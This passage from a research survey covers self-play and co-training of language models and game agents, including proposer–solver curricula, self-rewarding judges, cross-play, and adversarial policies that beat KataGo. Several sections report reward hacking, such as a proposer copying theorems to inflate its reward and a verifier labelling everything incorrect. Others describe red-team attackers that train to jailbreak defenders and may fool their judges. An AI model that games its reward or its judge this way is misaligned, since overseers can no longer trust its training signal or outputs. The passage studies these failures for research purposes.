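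A proposer can also settle into a few types of question. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that R-Zero's proposer lost most of its useful variety between the first and second rounds, though standard measures of varied wording didn't detect the change. The team blocked a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch so that it couldn't keep reusing the same phrases. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average on mathematics tests from 39.4% to 43.8%, but lowered the 4-billion-parameter solver's average from 38.3% to 36.5%.

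*CompassPlay* goes furthest towards making the proposer a teacher. Training on two tasks with the same success rate can build different skills, so the proposer is rewarded according to what the solver would learn. The reward is the cosine between two gradients, which show how the weights would change after training on the proposed task and after training on reference problems. In coding self-play, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics.

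But a more cooperative reward created a new shortcut. In a theorem-proving experiment, the proposer saw a theorem whose proof also served as the reference. It learned to copy the theorem, often changing only the names, because a copy produces nearly the same gradient as the original. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies. The researchers suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new problem differed from the original.

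## Generators and judges rewarded for agreeing

A cooperative reward led CompassPlay's proposer to copy theorems, but the case for cooperation is stronger when the two roles initially favour different answers. This can happen even when one language model plays both roles. For example, a model may favour one city when it writes an answer to "Where was Barack Obama born?" and another when it judges whether each city is correct. Rewarding agreement pushes the two roles towards the same answer, which improves accuracy if that answer is the better of the two.

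### The consensus game

Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, turned this disagreement into a game. One model plays a generator and a discriminator under different prompts:

1. A random draw picks the word "correct" or "incorrect", which only the generator sees.
2. The generator chooses an answer from a fixed list to convey that word.
3. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the word.
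4. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the list contains Honolulu, which is the right answer, and Nairobi. If the generator names Honolulu when given "correct" and Nairobi when given "incorrect", and the discriminator labels them the same way, both earn 1 every time. They earn the same if both swap the cities. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, and the reward does not favour the truthful one.

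Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each role for leaving its starting beliefs:

score = payoff − λ × D(new policy, starting policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a role keeps its original probabilities and grows as it moves away from them. Suppose both roles start 80% in favour of Honolulu. Moving to 100% in favour of Honolulu adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to D, while moving to 100% in favour of Nairobi adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61. These amounts are counted twice for each role, because the generator's input can be either of two words and the discriminator's can be either of two cities. With λ = 0.1, agreeing on Honolulu scores 0.96 and agreeing on Nairobi scores 0.68.

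The penalty makes the wrong agreement less attractive but doesn't always eliminate it. If only one role switched back to Honolulu, it would lose a payoff of 1 and reduce its penalty by less than 0.3. At λ = 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' standard value, the example has a second stable equilibrium in which both roles choose Nairobi about 96% of the time. At λ = 0.2, only the Honolulu equilibrium remains. The paper's procedure starts from the model's own beliefs, so it reaches Honolulu at either setting. If both roles had started 80% in favour of Nairobi, it would reach Nairobi just as reliably.

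The game is most useful when the roles initially disagree. If the generator gives Honolulu a probability of 40% and the discriminator gives it 80%, then at λ = 0.2 the only equilibrium puts the generator at 87% and the discriminator at 96%. Both roles end up favoring the answer that the more confident role favored at the start, which helps if more confident answers tend to be more accurate.

### How much agreement added

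Jacob and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA, an early family of open models. The second column below gives results from scoring each answer without the game, by comparing its probability under a prompt for a correct answer with its probability under a prompt for an incorrect one.

| Accuracy of LLaMA-7B (%) | Generator | Generator with contrast | Discriminator | After the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
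| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |

On ARC-Challenge the game beat the ordinary generator by 11 points, but 9.2 of those points came from the contrast between prompts alone. On MMLU the game scored close to the better of the model's two roles but did not surpass it. On the GSM8K word problems it scored 15.1%, compared with 14.7% for a majority vote, a difference within the noise. On HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 61.1% with the game and 69.2% with the discriminator alone. Changing the penalties raised the game's score to 70.6%.

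The game adjusts only the probabilities of the listed answers, not the model's weights, so the discriminator can't become more lenient from one question to the next.

### A writer that trains on its own verdicts

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues updated a model's weights using its own judgments. Llama 2 70B wrote candidate answers to instructions and scored them under a judge prompt. They then trained it on the resulting preferences with DPO, as in AdvGame, and the updated model wrote and judged the next round. After three rounds, they reported, the model was better at both following instructions and judging. It outperformed Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

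Such a loop tends to raise the scores the model gives itself, whether or not those scores are right. If the judge slightly favours length, the longer of two equally good answers wins, and the next round's answers are longer. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness and a preference for the model's own writing among the known biases of model judges. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2025 paper on step-by-step judging, reports that existing methods did poorly on mathematics.

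*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes the purest form of self-preference, in which an answer's reward is the log-probability that the model gives it. Training then fits the change in two answers' log-odds to the difference in their rewards. An exact fit squares the odds between them every round, so a 60% chance of one answer over the other rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This helps on questions where the model's most likely answer is usually right, but reinforces its errors on other questions. The reward also favours short answers, because each added word can only lower a text's probability. The direction of any drift in length therefore depends on the judge.

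Zhu and colleagues measured how accurate the judge has to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions, using GPT-5 as the reference, and deliberately corrupted some of the model's verdicts:

| Verdicts that initially matched GPT-5's | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no corruption) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

A repeat of the corrupted runs used a judge that stayed frozen after the first update. In runs that started at 72.1% agreement, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge kept changing and by 0.1 points when it was frozen. Most of the damage therefore came from the feedback between the roles, not from the first batch of bad labels. The threshold varies with the model. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% agreement, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any corruption.

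The same coupling can also help. With reliable labels, the gradients for better answers and better judging mostly pointed in similar directions, so practice in one role improved the other. When training concentrated on questions that the judge got wrong, the gradients conflicted. Zhu and colleagues reduced the harm by halving the part of each update that would change the judge's scores on 16 sample answers. The 3B model's final quality was 84.4% with this change and 45.4% without it, but still lower than before training.

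### Training a judge on something other than agreement

Freezing the judge prevents drift, but a frozen judge can't learn to assess better answers. Three newer systems train the judge on a signal that doesn't depend on whether it approves of an answer.

*RL Tango* (2025) trains two separate 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with known answers. A generator solves the problems, and a verifier judges each step and the whole solution. The generator earns reward for a correct final answer and for steps that the verifier approves. The verifier earns reward when its overall verdict matches the known result, plus a smaller reward for format, so it gains nothing by approving a wrong solution. The weight on the verifier's step scores falls during training, which limits how much the generator can gain by fooling the verifier.

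Even with known answers, the verifier learned to label everything incorrect early in training, because most solutions were wrong. If 90 solutions in 100 are wrong, that label is right 90% of the time. The researchers reweighted the examples by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in each group, correct or wrong, so in this case each correct solution would count three times as much as each wrong one.

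With the verifier, the generator averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. In a smaller experiment on joining the last letters of words, a generator trained with a frozen, inaccurate verifier did worse than one trained with no verifier. These experiments used known answers throughout, so they don't show how the generator and verifier would behave without them.

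*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write questions, answer them and judge both, without known answers. The solver's reward depends on the judge's score, but the judge is rewarded only for stating one score in the required format, not for approving answers or judging them correctly. Its accuracy depends on what the model already knows and on strict instructions, which limit an answer with any factual error to 3 points out of 10. The judge also filters out questions that it scores below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

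| Version of Multi-Agent Evolve | Average on 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.33 |
| Full method | 59.87 |
| No judge training | 57.24 |
| No solver training | 57.79 |
| No question filter | 56.15 |

Removing the filter hurt results the most, which fits the finding by Pu and colleagues that the choice of training tasks can matter more than the reward. They also explain that a reward for agreement can't replace the filter, because ambiguous tasks can earn higher agreement than clear ones and training then favours the ambiguous tasks.

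The judge's contribution is harder to interpret. Training the judge only on format added 2.6 points, more than training the solver did. As in Absolute Zero, a role still changes through the shared weights when its training is off, so these comparisons can't isolate what each role learned. The full method also started from 967 human-written questions, but did not use their answers.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train the judge on pairs of answers whose order is fixed in advance. A challenger writes tasks that should earn the solver low scores, and the solver tries to score highly. The judge is a separate reward model that already has training in human preferences. It learns from two kinds of pair:

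- **Solver over challenger:** both answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer.
- **Assembled over direct:** the solver answers a task in parts, and the combined answer counts as better than its attempt at the whole task.

These labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, but they rest on assumptions that can be wrong. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. It chose the solver's answer over the challenger's in 87.9% of decided cases at first and in about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It chose the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of the labels ranking that answer higher were initially the wrong way round. From the fourth round on, it chose the assembled answer more than half the time, and eventually 70–80% of the time.

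| Qwen3-4B-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| No assembled answers | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| No challenger answers | 53.68 | 19.55 |

Most of the improvement remained when the judge was frozen, especially on checkable tasks. Training the judge helped more on open-ended tasks, and the benefit appeared after the third round, when the frozen-judge version levelled off. Chu and colleagues warn that a judge trained on its own rankings could reinforce its biases, but these comparisons don't include such a judge.

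### Measuring private conventions in Hanabi

A high score from a jointly trained judge could reflect good answers or a convention that works only between that judge and its generator. Researchers studying cooperative games separate the two with cross-play, which pairs players from different training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure as the average score with the training partner minus the average with partners from other runs. A large gap means the players rely on arbitrary conventions.

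In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found a large gap between how well Hanabi agents scored with their training partners and with agents from other training runs. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give hints to help their partner play cards in the right order. The partners share a score of up to 25. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

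During training, the Other-Play method randomly relabels the colours for each player separately. A convention that gives one colour a special meaning then fails, because the partner sees a different colour. Some agents were also trained to predict whether a card could be played or discarded.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
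| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play with their own partners. The prediction task helped more than relabelling, perhaps because it tied the agents' decisions to facts about the cards. Relabelling can't prevent every convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

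Twenty people played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the best available self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners from other runs of its own method, so playing well with such partners doesn't guarantee playing well with people.

Wolski and colleagues tested whether details of the code matter too. They trained 22 versions of Other-Play on another cooperative game, Yokai, and discarded 11 whose agents scored too low even with their own partners. Agents from the other 11 scored about as well with partners from a different version (4.85) as with partners from other runs of their own version (4.89). Changing the random seed was therefore a fair test for that method and game.

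*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, for an idealised form of training, a strong enough reward for randomness leads every run to the same joint policy. Similarly, the penalty in the consensus game leaves only one equilibrium when λ is large enough. In Hanabi, the paper's method set a new record for cross-play between seeds.

### When agreement is evidence

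Cross-play could test writers and judges in the same way. If a writer's answers score well only with the judge from its own run, the pair has learned a convention, much like the reversed claims in Deal or No Deal. But cross-play can't reveal an error that every run inherits from the original model. If that model has learned the false claim that Obama was born in Nairobi, writers and judges from separate runs can all agree on it.

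Agreement between the writer and the judge is evidence that an answer is right when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the writer is right 70% of the time, and the judge is independently right 80% of the time. They agree on 62% of questions, and about 90% of the agreed answers are right. If the judge instead learns to copy the writer, they agree on every question, but only 70% of the agreed answers are right. Cooperation helps if training improves either role while leaving the judge able to disagree with the writer, as RL Tango's known answers are meant to do.

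## Go programs, simulated robots and opponents they never trained against

Partners who share a reward can earn it through a private convention. In Go or simulated wrestling, the players have opposite rewards and the rules decide who wins, so there is no shared reward to protect and no judge to fool. These games therefore test whether opposition alone makes players robust. Researchers have frozen strong players and trained new opponents against them, and the new opponents won most of the games despite playing badly.

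### Exploitability in a game small enough to solve

A kicker shoots a penalty to the left or right, and a goalkeeper dives to one of the same two sides. The kicker earns 1 for a goal and −1 for a save, and the goalkeeper earns the opposite. If the goalkeeper guesses the side correctly, it saves every shot on the left but only half of those on the right. The kicker's average payoffs are:

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
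|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | −1 | 1 |
| Kicker shoots right | 1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, each player chooses left a third of the time, and the kicker averages 1/3. If training instead ends with both players choosing each side half the time, the kicker averages 1/4.

To measure exploitability, hold one player fixed and work out the other's best response. Against this goalkeeper, the kicker does best to shoot right every time, which earns 0.5. Against this kicker, the goalkeeper does best to dive left every time, which holds the kicker to 0. A measure called NashConv adds up what each player would gain by switching to its best response:

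NashConv = (0.5 − 0.25) + (0.25 − 0) = 0.5

NashConv is zero only at equilibrium. Here it is 0.5, and dividing it by the number of players gives the pair's average exploitability, 0.25. Relative to the equilibrium value of 1/3, the goalkeeper's exploitability is 1/6 and the kicker's is 1/3, which also add up to 0.5.

Suppose a researcher can't calculate the best response and instead trains a kicker to find the goalkeeper's weakness. If the new kicker learns to shoot right 80% of the time, it earns 0.4, which proves an exploitability of at least 0.07. If it learns to shoot right only 60% of the time, it earns 0.3. That is below the equilibrium value, so this result reveals no weakness, although the goalkeeper is as weak as before. A trained opponent therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because its failure may just mean that it trained badly.

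### When the best response has to be learned

Computers can calculate exact best responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) trains a best response instead. Once one player's policy is frozen, the other player faces a single-player problem that reinforcement learning can work on. The method combines a neural network with tree search, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. The search uses the frozen policy for the opponent's moves and, in card games, to work out which hidden cards the opponent is likely to hold.

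In seven small games with known answers, the method found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv of players that were close to equilibrium. In larger games, a lower bound can be far below the true value. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, the method won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. When free to bet, an older method designed for poker won 522 or 763 against the original Slumbot, but it won as much as 4,020 when its designers let it only check or call until the third round of betting.

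In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained opponents that won about 20% of games against one version of AlphaZero and 40% against another. These win rates don't show a weakness in AlphaZero, but the opponents had trained against it at full strength from the start. When training began with AlphaZero limited to one search step per move and raised the limit in stages to 800, the estimated win rate rose to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, read the results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 steps. On either reading, the earlier failures came from the training schedule, not from AlphaZero's robustness.

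The two versions also show why a head-to-head match can't replace this test. The version that lost only 20% of games to its trained opponent won just 23.25% of its games against the other version. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker player was less exploitable. They may be right, but comparing two lower bounds can't establish this, since a better search might have raised either bound.

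### A blocker that wins by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked players that other researchers had trained through self-play in simulated robotics games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each had its own policy, trained against randomly chosen older versions of the other. Training the players for these games took 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

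Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The original blocker had won 47% of games, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over even though the blocker had not touched it.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position with a typical starting position. With the blocker hidden, the runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker. Hiding the original blocker instead raised the runner's losses from 47% of games to 78%. The new blocker was therefore winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

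Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the new blocker must have won by finding particular positions that disrupted the runner's policy, not merely by being unfamiliar.

The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, a player that falls over loses, so the new opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three frozen wrestlers fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the new opponent won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of its input. A humanoid's position takes 24 numbers to describe, and a four-legged robot's takes 15. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, so the comparison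 can't show that input size caused the difference.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A second adversarial blocker, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner up. A runner retrained only against the first adversarial blocker also forgot how to play against the original blocker.

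Sharing weights can't explain these failures, because the runner and the blocker had separate policies. Playing against past opponents had not prevented them either.

### How an opponent that amateurs can beat defeats KataGo

The simulated robots were less skilled than people at their tasks, so better players might not have had the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses one network to play both colours. Black and White need almost the same skills, so conflict between the roles' gradients should not matter much.

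Their adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own turns. It could query KataGo's network on any position and use the output to look ahead, but it had no access to the weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so it first played against early checkpoints. As it improved, it faced stronger checkpoints, and then a KataGo that searched further ahead.

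The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

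A second adversary, trained against this patched version, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also works on the unpatched program:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
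|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, but they show that much more search does not remove the weakness.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives the figure as 10%. This training did not make the adversary a strong Go player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking of skill can describe all three results.

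People can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and used it without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs. The trained adversary was less successful against programs it had never trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

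Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A player that faces only equally strong opponents that judge positions the same way has little reason to explore. If both players wrongly judge a ring of stones to be safe, neither tries to capture it, and neither loses a game because of the mistake. The zero-sum game would reward the capture if either player tried it.

### Retrained and differently built networks

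In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo searching only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of games against a KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move.

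Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, along with two defences of their own. They trained new opponents against each frozen network:

| Defended network | New opponent's method | Network's search steps | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
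| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture them, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevents it from doing so. The May 2024 network had trained on examples of this attack and of the newer ring attacks, but another variant of the ring attack still beat it in most games.

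In the nine-round defence, the network and an attacker took turns training. The network played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat almost all the attackers it had met, though it rarely won every game. Humans can barely tell the ring attacks apart and find them equally easy to stop, but what the network learned about one did not reliably help it against the next.

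The defence did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against a network searching 512 steps won only 4% when the network searched 4,096. But the defence also took a lot of compute, because finding the attacks required 18 times as much as training the network to resist them. The hardened network was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the KataGo network it started from.

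Another possible explanation was that KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks. These build up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might learn a local test of safety that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer through the same kind of self-play. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without further training, and a fine-tuned version of the adversary won 78%.

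The attacker's 467% budget in the table is large because it includes all the earlier training against KataGo. Fine-tuning alone took about 410 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 563 for the transformer.

The result shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. It doesn't prove that self-play causes it, because Tseng and colleagues had no equally strong network trained without self-play for comparison. They leave open whether the weakness comes from deep learning more generally.

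Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help Go programs resist the ring attack. When Ju, Wu and colleagues did this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), the attack's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. According to Tseng and colleagues, however, this test used a set of positions from the original attack, so it doesn't show how a new adversary would do. KataGo's retrained networks also stopped the original attack almost completely, until the adversary trained against them.

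Training a new adversary to find a policy's weaknesses is slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied collection of game situations in which a frozen policy fails. This is much faster because it needs no training or gradients.

### Past opponents, leagues and populations

If self-play fails because a copy is too similar to the player, a natural remedy is to add other opponents. The runner practiced against older versions of the blocker, but this did not help enough, perhaps because none of those versions had trained specifically to find the runner's weaknesses.

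DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, trained in a league of many AI players with different objectives. Some, called exploiters, trained only to beat the main players, which then had to learn to defend themselves. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank on the game's public ladder. That rank reflects how well it played against the people it met there, but it doesn't measure how well a new opponent could do after training against a frozen AlphaStar.

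Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, did measure this for a simpler kind of population. They trained one main player against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. All the players trained for equally long, so the total amount of training was n + 1 times the main player's. They then froze the main player and trained new adversaries against it.

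In Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat a self-play policy that had trained for 25 million. Against a policy trained with a population of 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps, but that policy took about 80 times as much training as the self-play policy.

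Even that gain depends on how long the adversaries train before they are measured. With training of up to 50 million steps, adversaries eventually beat the population-trained players on average, while adversaries of the self-play players got worse after about 20 million steps. Ordinary self-play would therefore look safer if judged by the final scores. Czempin and Gleave think that training an adversary against self-play policies may be less stable, which would make the late scores a poor measure of robustness.

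Training against several opponents worked better in the other game, Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out by watching. Two opponents were enough to protect the player that has to guess. An adversary given as much training as this player was no more successful against it than its normal opponents were, and larger populations added little protection. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a few broad strategies, so a small population covers them. If so, a player needs more opponents in games that allow more strategies, such as Go, which allows a great many.

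Another approach is to minimise exploitability directly. *ApproxED* (2023) trains models of each player's best response alongside the players, and adjusts the players to reduce what those responses would gain. This worked better than earlier methods in small games with continuous choices, where ordinary training often cycles. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest trying methods that approximate an equilibrium more directly, including those behind successful poker and Stratego programs, but neither team tested them on Go.

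### Testing a language model with a new opponent

KataGo's self-play record did not reveal its weakness, and a language model's win rate against its training partner is no better as evidence of robustness. A stronger test is to freeze the model, train a new opponent against it, and report the opponent's win rate and training budget. Without the budget, a reader can't tell whether a low win rate means that the model is robust or that the opponent was barely trained.

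The opponent also needs some early successes to learn from, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against weaker versions of KataGo. A researcher testing a language model could likewise start with earlier checkpoints of the defender.

Piche and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025 in their coin-dividing game, and a new opponent could not exploit the Advantage Alignment model. The result is encouraging, but KataGo also withstood its first adversary after one rule change and then lost to the next adversary.

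Safety researchers often use a cheaper test, in which an existing attack method searches for prompts that work on a particular model. Paulus and colleagues applied three such methods to Qwen2.5-7B, along with AdvGame's own trained attacker:

| Attack success (%) | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
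| AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

TAP and PAIR write readable prompts, while GCG uses the model's gradients to build a string of text that often looks meaningless. AdvGame's defender is much safer than Self-RedTeam's against TAP and PAIR, but slightly less safe against GCG.

The 11.3% in the bottom row is the weakest evidence of robustness, because AdvGame's defender had trained against that attacker. These attacks adapt their prompts to the defender but do not train a new policy against it. Cross-play, which pairs an attacker from one safety system with a defender from another, has a similar limit because the attacker learned to beat a different defender.

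An attacker may also have more ways to confuse a language model than to confuse a game player. In Simple Push, Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful adversary until they let the players send each other one of 50 symbols at each step. The symbols had no effect on the game or the score, and a perfect player would have ignored them, but the adversary could use them to confuse its opponent. The attack failed with fewer than 25 symbols. A chatbot's user controls far more of the model's input, and the model can't ignore that text because it also contains the request.

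In safety tests, researchers also have to check whether a new attacker has found a weakness in the defender or in the judge that rewards it. The rules of Go determine every win against KataGo, but an attacker rewarded by a judge may learn to draw out harmless replies that the judge labels as harmful. Researchers can check for this by scoring the attacker's successes with a second judge or by having people read a sample.

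## Prompts, adapters, copies or different models: how far to separate the roles

The simulated runner and blocker had separate policies, yet a new opponent still found the runner's weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a similar result for an adversary that learns which moves to take away from a self-play agent. In small games, the damage was about the same whether the players shared one table of move values or had one each. Players with separate neural networks also failed badly in Leduc hold'em, a simple form of poker. Separating the roles therefore isn't enough to make them robust, though it can fix narrower problems, depending on what the roles still share.

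### What each degree shares and costs

In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy of the weight and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 GB, plus memory for the text being processed. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. The table gives the resulting totals for two roles, assuming each adapter is 1% of the network's size.

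| Separation | What the roles share | Memory | Failures it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts | All weights | 112 GB | None |
| Adapters | The frozen network | 16 GB | Gradient coupling |
| Separately trained copies | Starting weights and pretraining data | 224 GB | Gradient coupling |
| Different models | Possibly some pretraining data | 224 GB | Gradient coupling, some shared blind spots |

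Adapters need little extra memory because the main network stays frozen. Two roles that share one adapter and differ only in their prompts would need about 15 GB, and giving each role its own adapter would add only about 1 GB. Separate adapters also remove the weak gradient conflict that La Malfa and colleagues measured in shared weights. *ACE* (2026) uses separate adapters for the same reason, one for a model that writes programs and one for an adversary that writes tests for them, but doesn't test this choice.

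Training the copies in turn reduces the total memory to about 126 GB, because the idle copy only has to produce text, which takes 14 GB. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training several roles together, lists extra computing and harder optimisation as further drawbacks of full separation. Sharing a model saves training time only if practice in one role also improves the other, because both roles still have to write text and learn from it.

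Roles can accommodate each other however far they are separated. Even two unrelated models can adjust to each other through the text they exchange, as long as the reward favours it.

### PasoDoble and R-Zero: two copies of one model

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, trained two copies of a model as proposer and solver. In their system, PasoDoble, the proposer reads a passage from a collection of mathematical texts and writes a question with an answer. The solver tries the question several times and earns 1 whenever it matches the proposer's answer. If p is the share of attempts that match, the proposer earns:

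- 1.1 − p + 0.2 × diversity, if p is above 0.2 and diversity is at least 0.3
- 0 otherwise

Diversity is the share of the proposer's recent questions whose wording differs enough from the new one. Suppose the solver matches the answer in two of six attempts and 90% of recent questions differ enough. The proposer then earns 0.77 + 0.18 = 0.95, but it would earn nothing if only one attempt matched. Above the threshold, the proposer loses exactly what the solver gains when p rises. Below it, both do better if the question becomes easier.

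The threshold also removes many questions with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the proposer's answers with GPT-5 mini's. The two agreed on 73% of the questions the solver trains on, which are those above the threshold that it sometimes missed. They agreed on 31% of the questions at or below the threshold.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from two copies of one model, but its proposer has no texts to read, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. Improvement ended sooner in R-Zero than in PasoDoble. R-Zero's 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked at step 15, and its 4-billion-parameter model peaked at step 45, then dropped sharply by step 60. *R-Diverse*, a later paper on the same kind of loop, also describes early gains that fade. PasoDoble's 1.7-billion-parameter solver rose from 44.5% to about 63% on MATH-500 in 120 steps, then fluctuated between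 61% and 67%, with its best result at step 360. The models and training settings differ, so the step counts are only roughly comparable.

Both systems use two copies, so the degree of separation can't explain why PasoDoble kept improving for longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute R-Zero's plateau to training its models separately instead of against each other. Their results cast doubt on this. A version of PasoDoble that trains the roles in turn, as R-Zero does, averaged 39.6 on six mathematics tests, compared with 38.3 for simultaneous training. The mathematical texts may matter more, since the average for PasoDoble's 4-billion-parameter solver fell from 51.2 to 46.2 without them.

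### One network compared with two

Both papers also tried a single network in both roles, as did *Tool-R0* (2026). In Tool-R0, a proposer writes a user's request, a list of software tools and the correct tool call, and a solver has to produce that call. The table gives the solver's average score on each paper's own tests. The R-Zero results are from after 45 steps.
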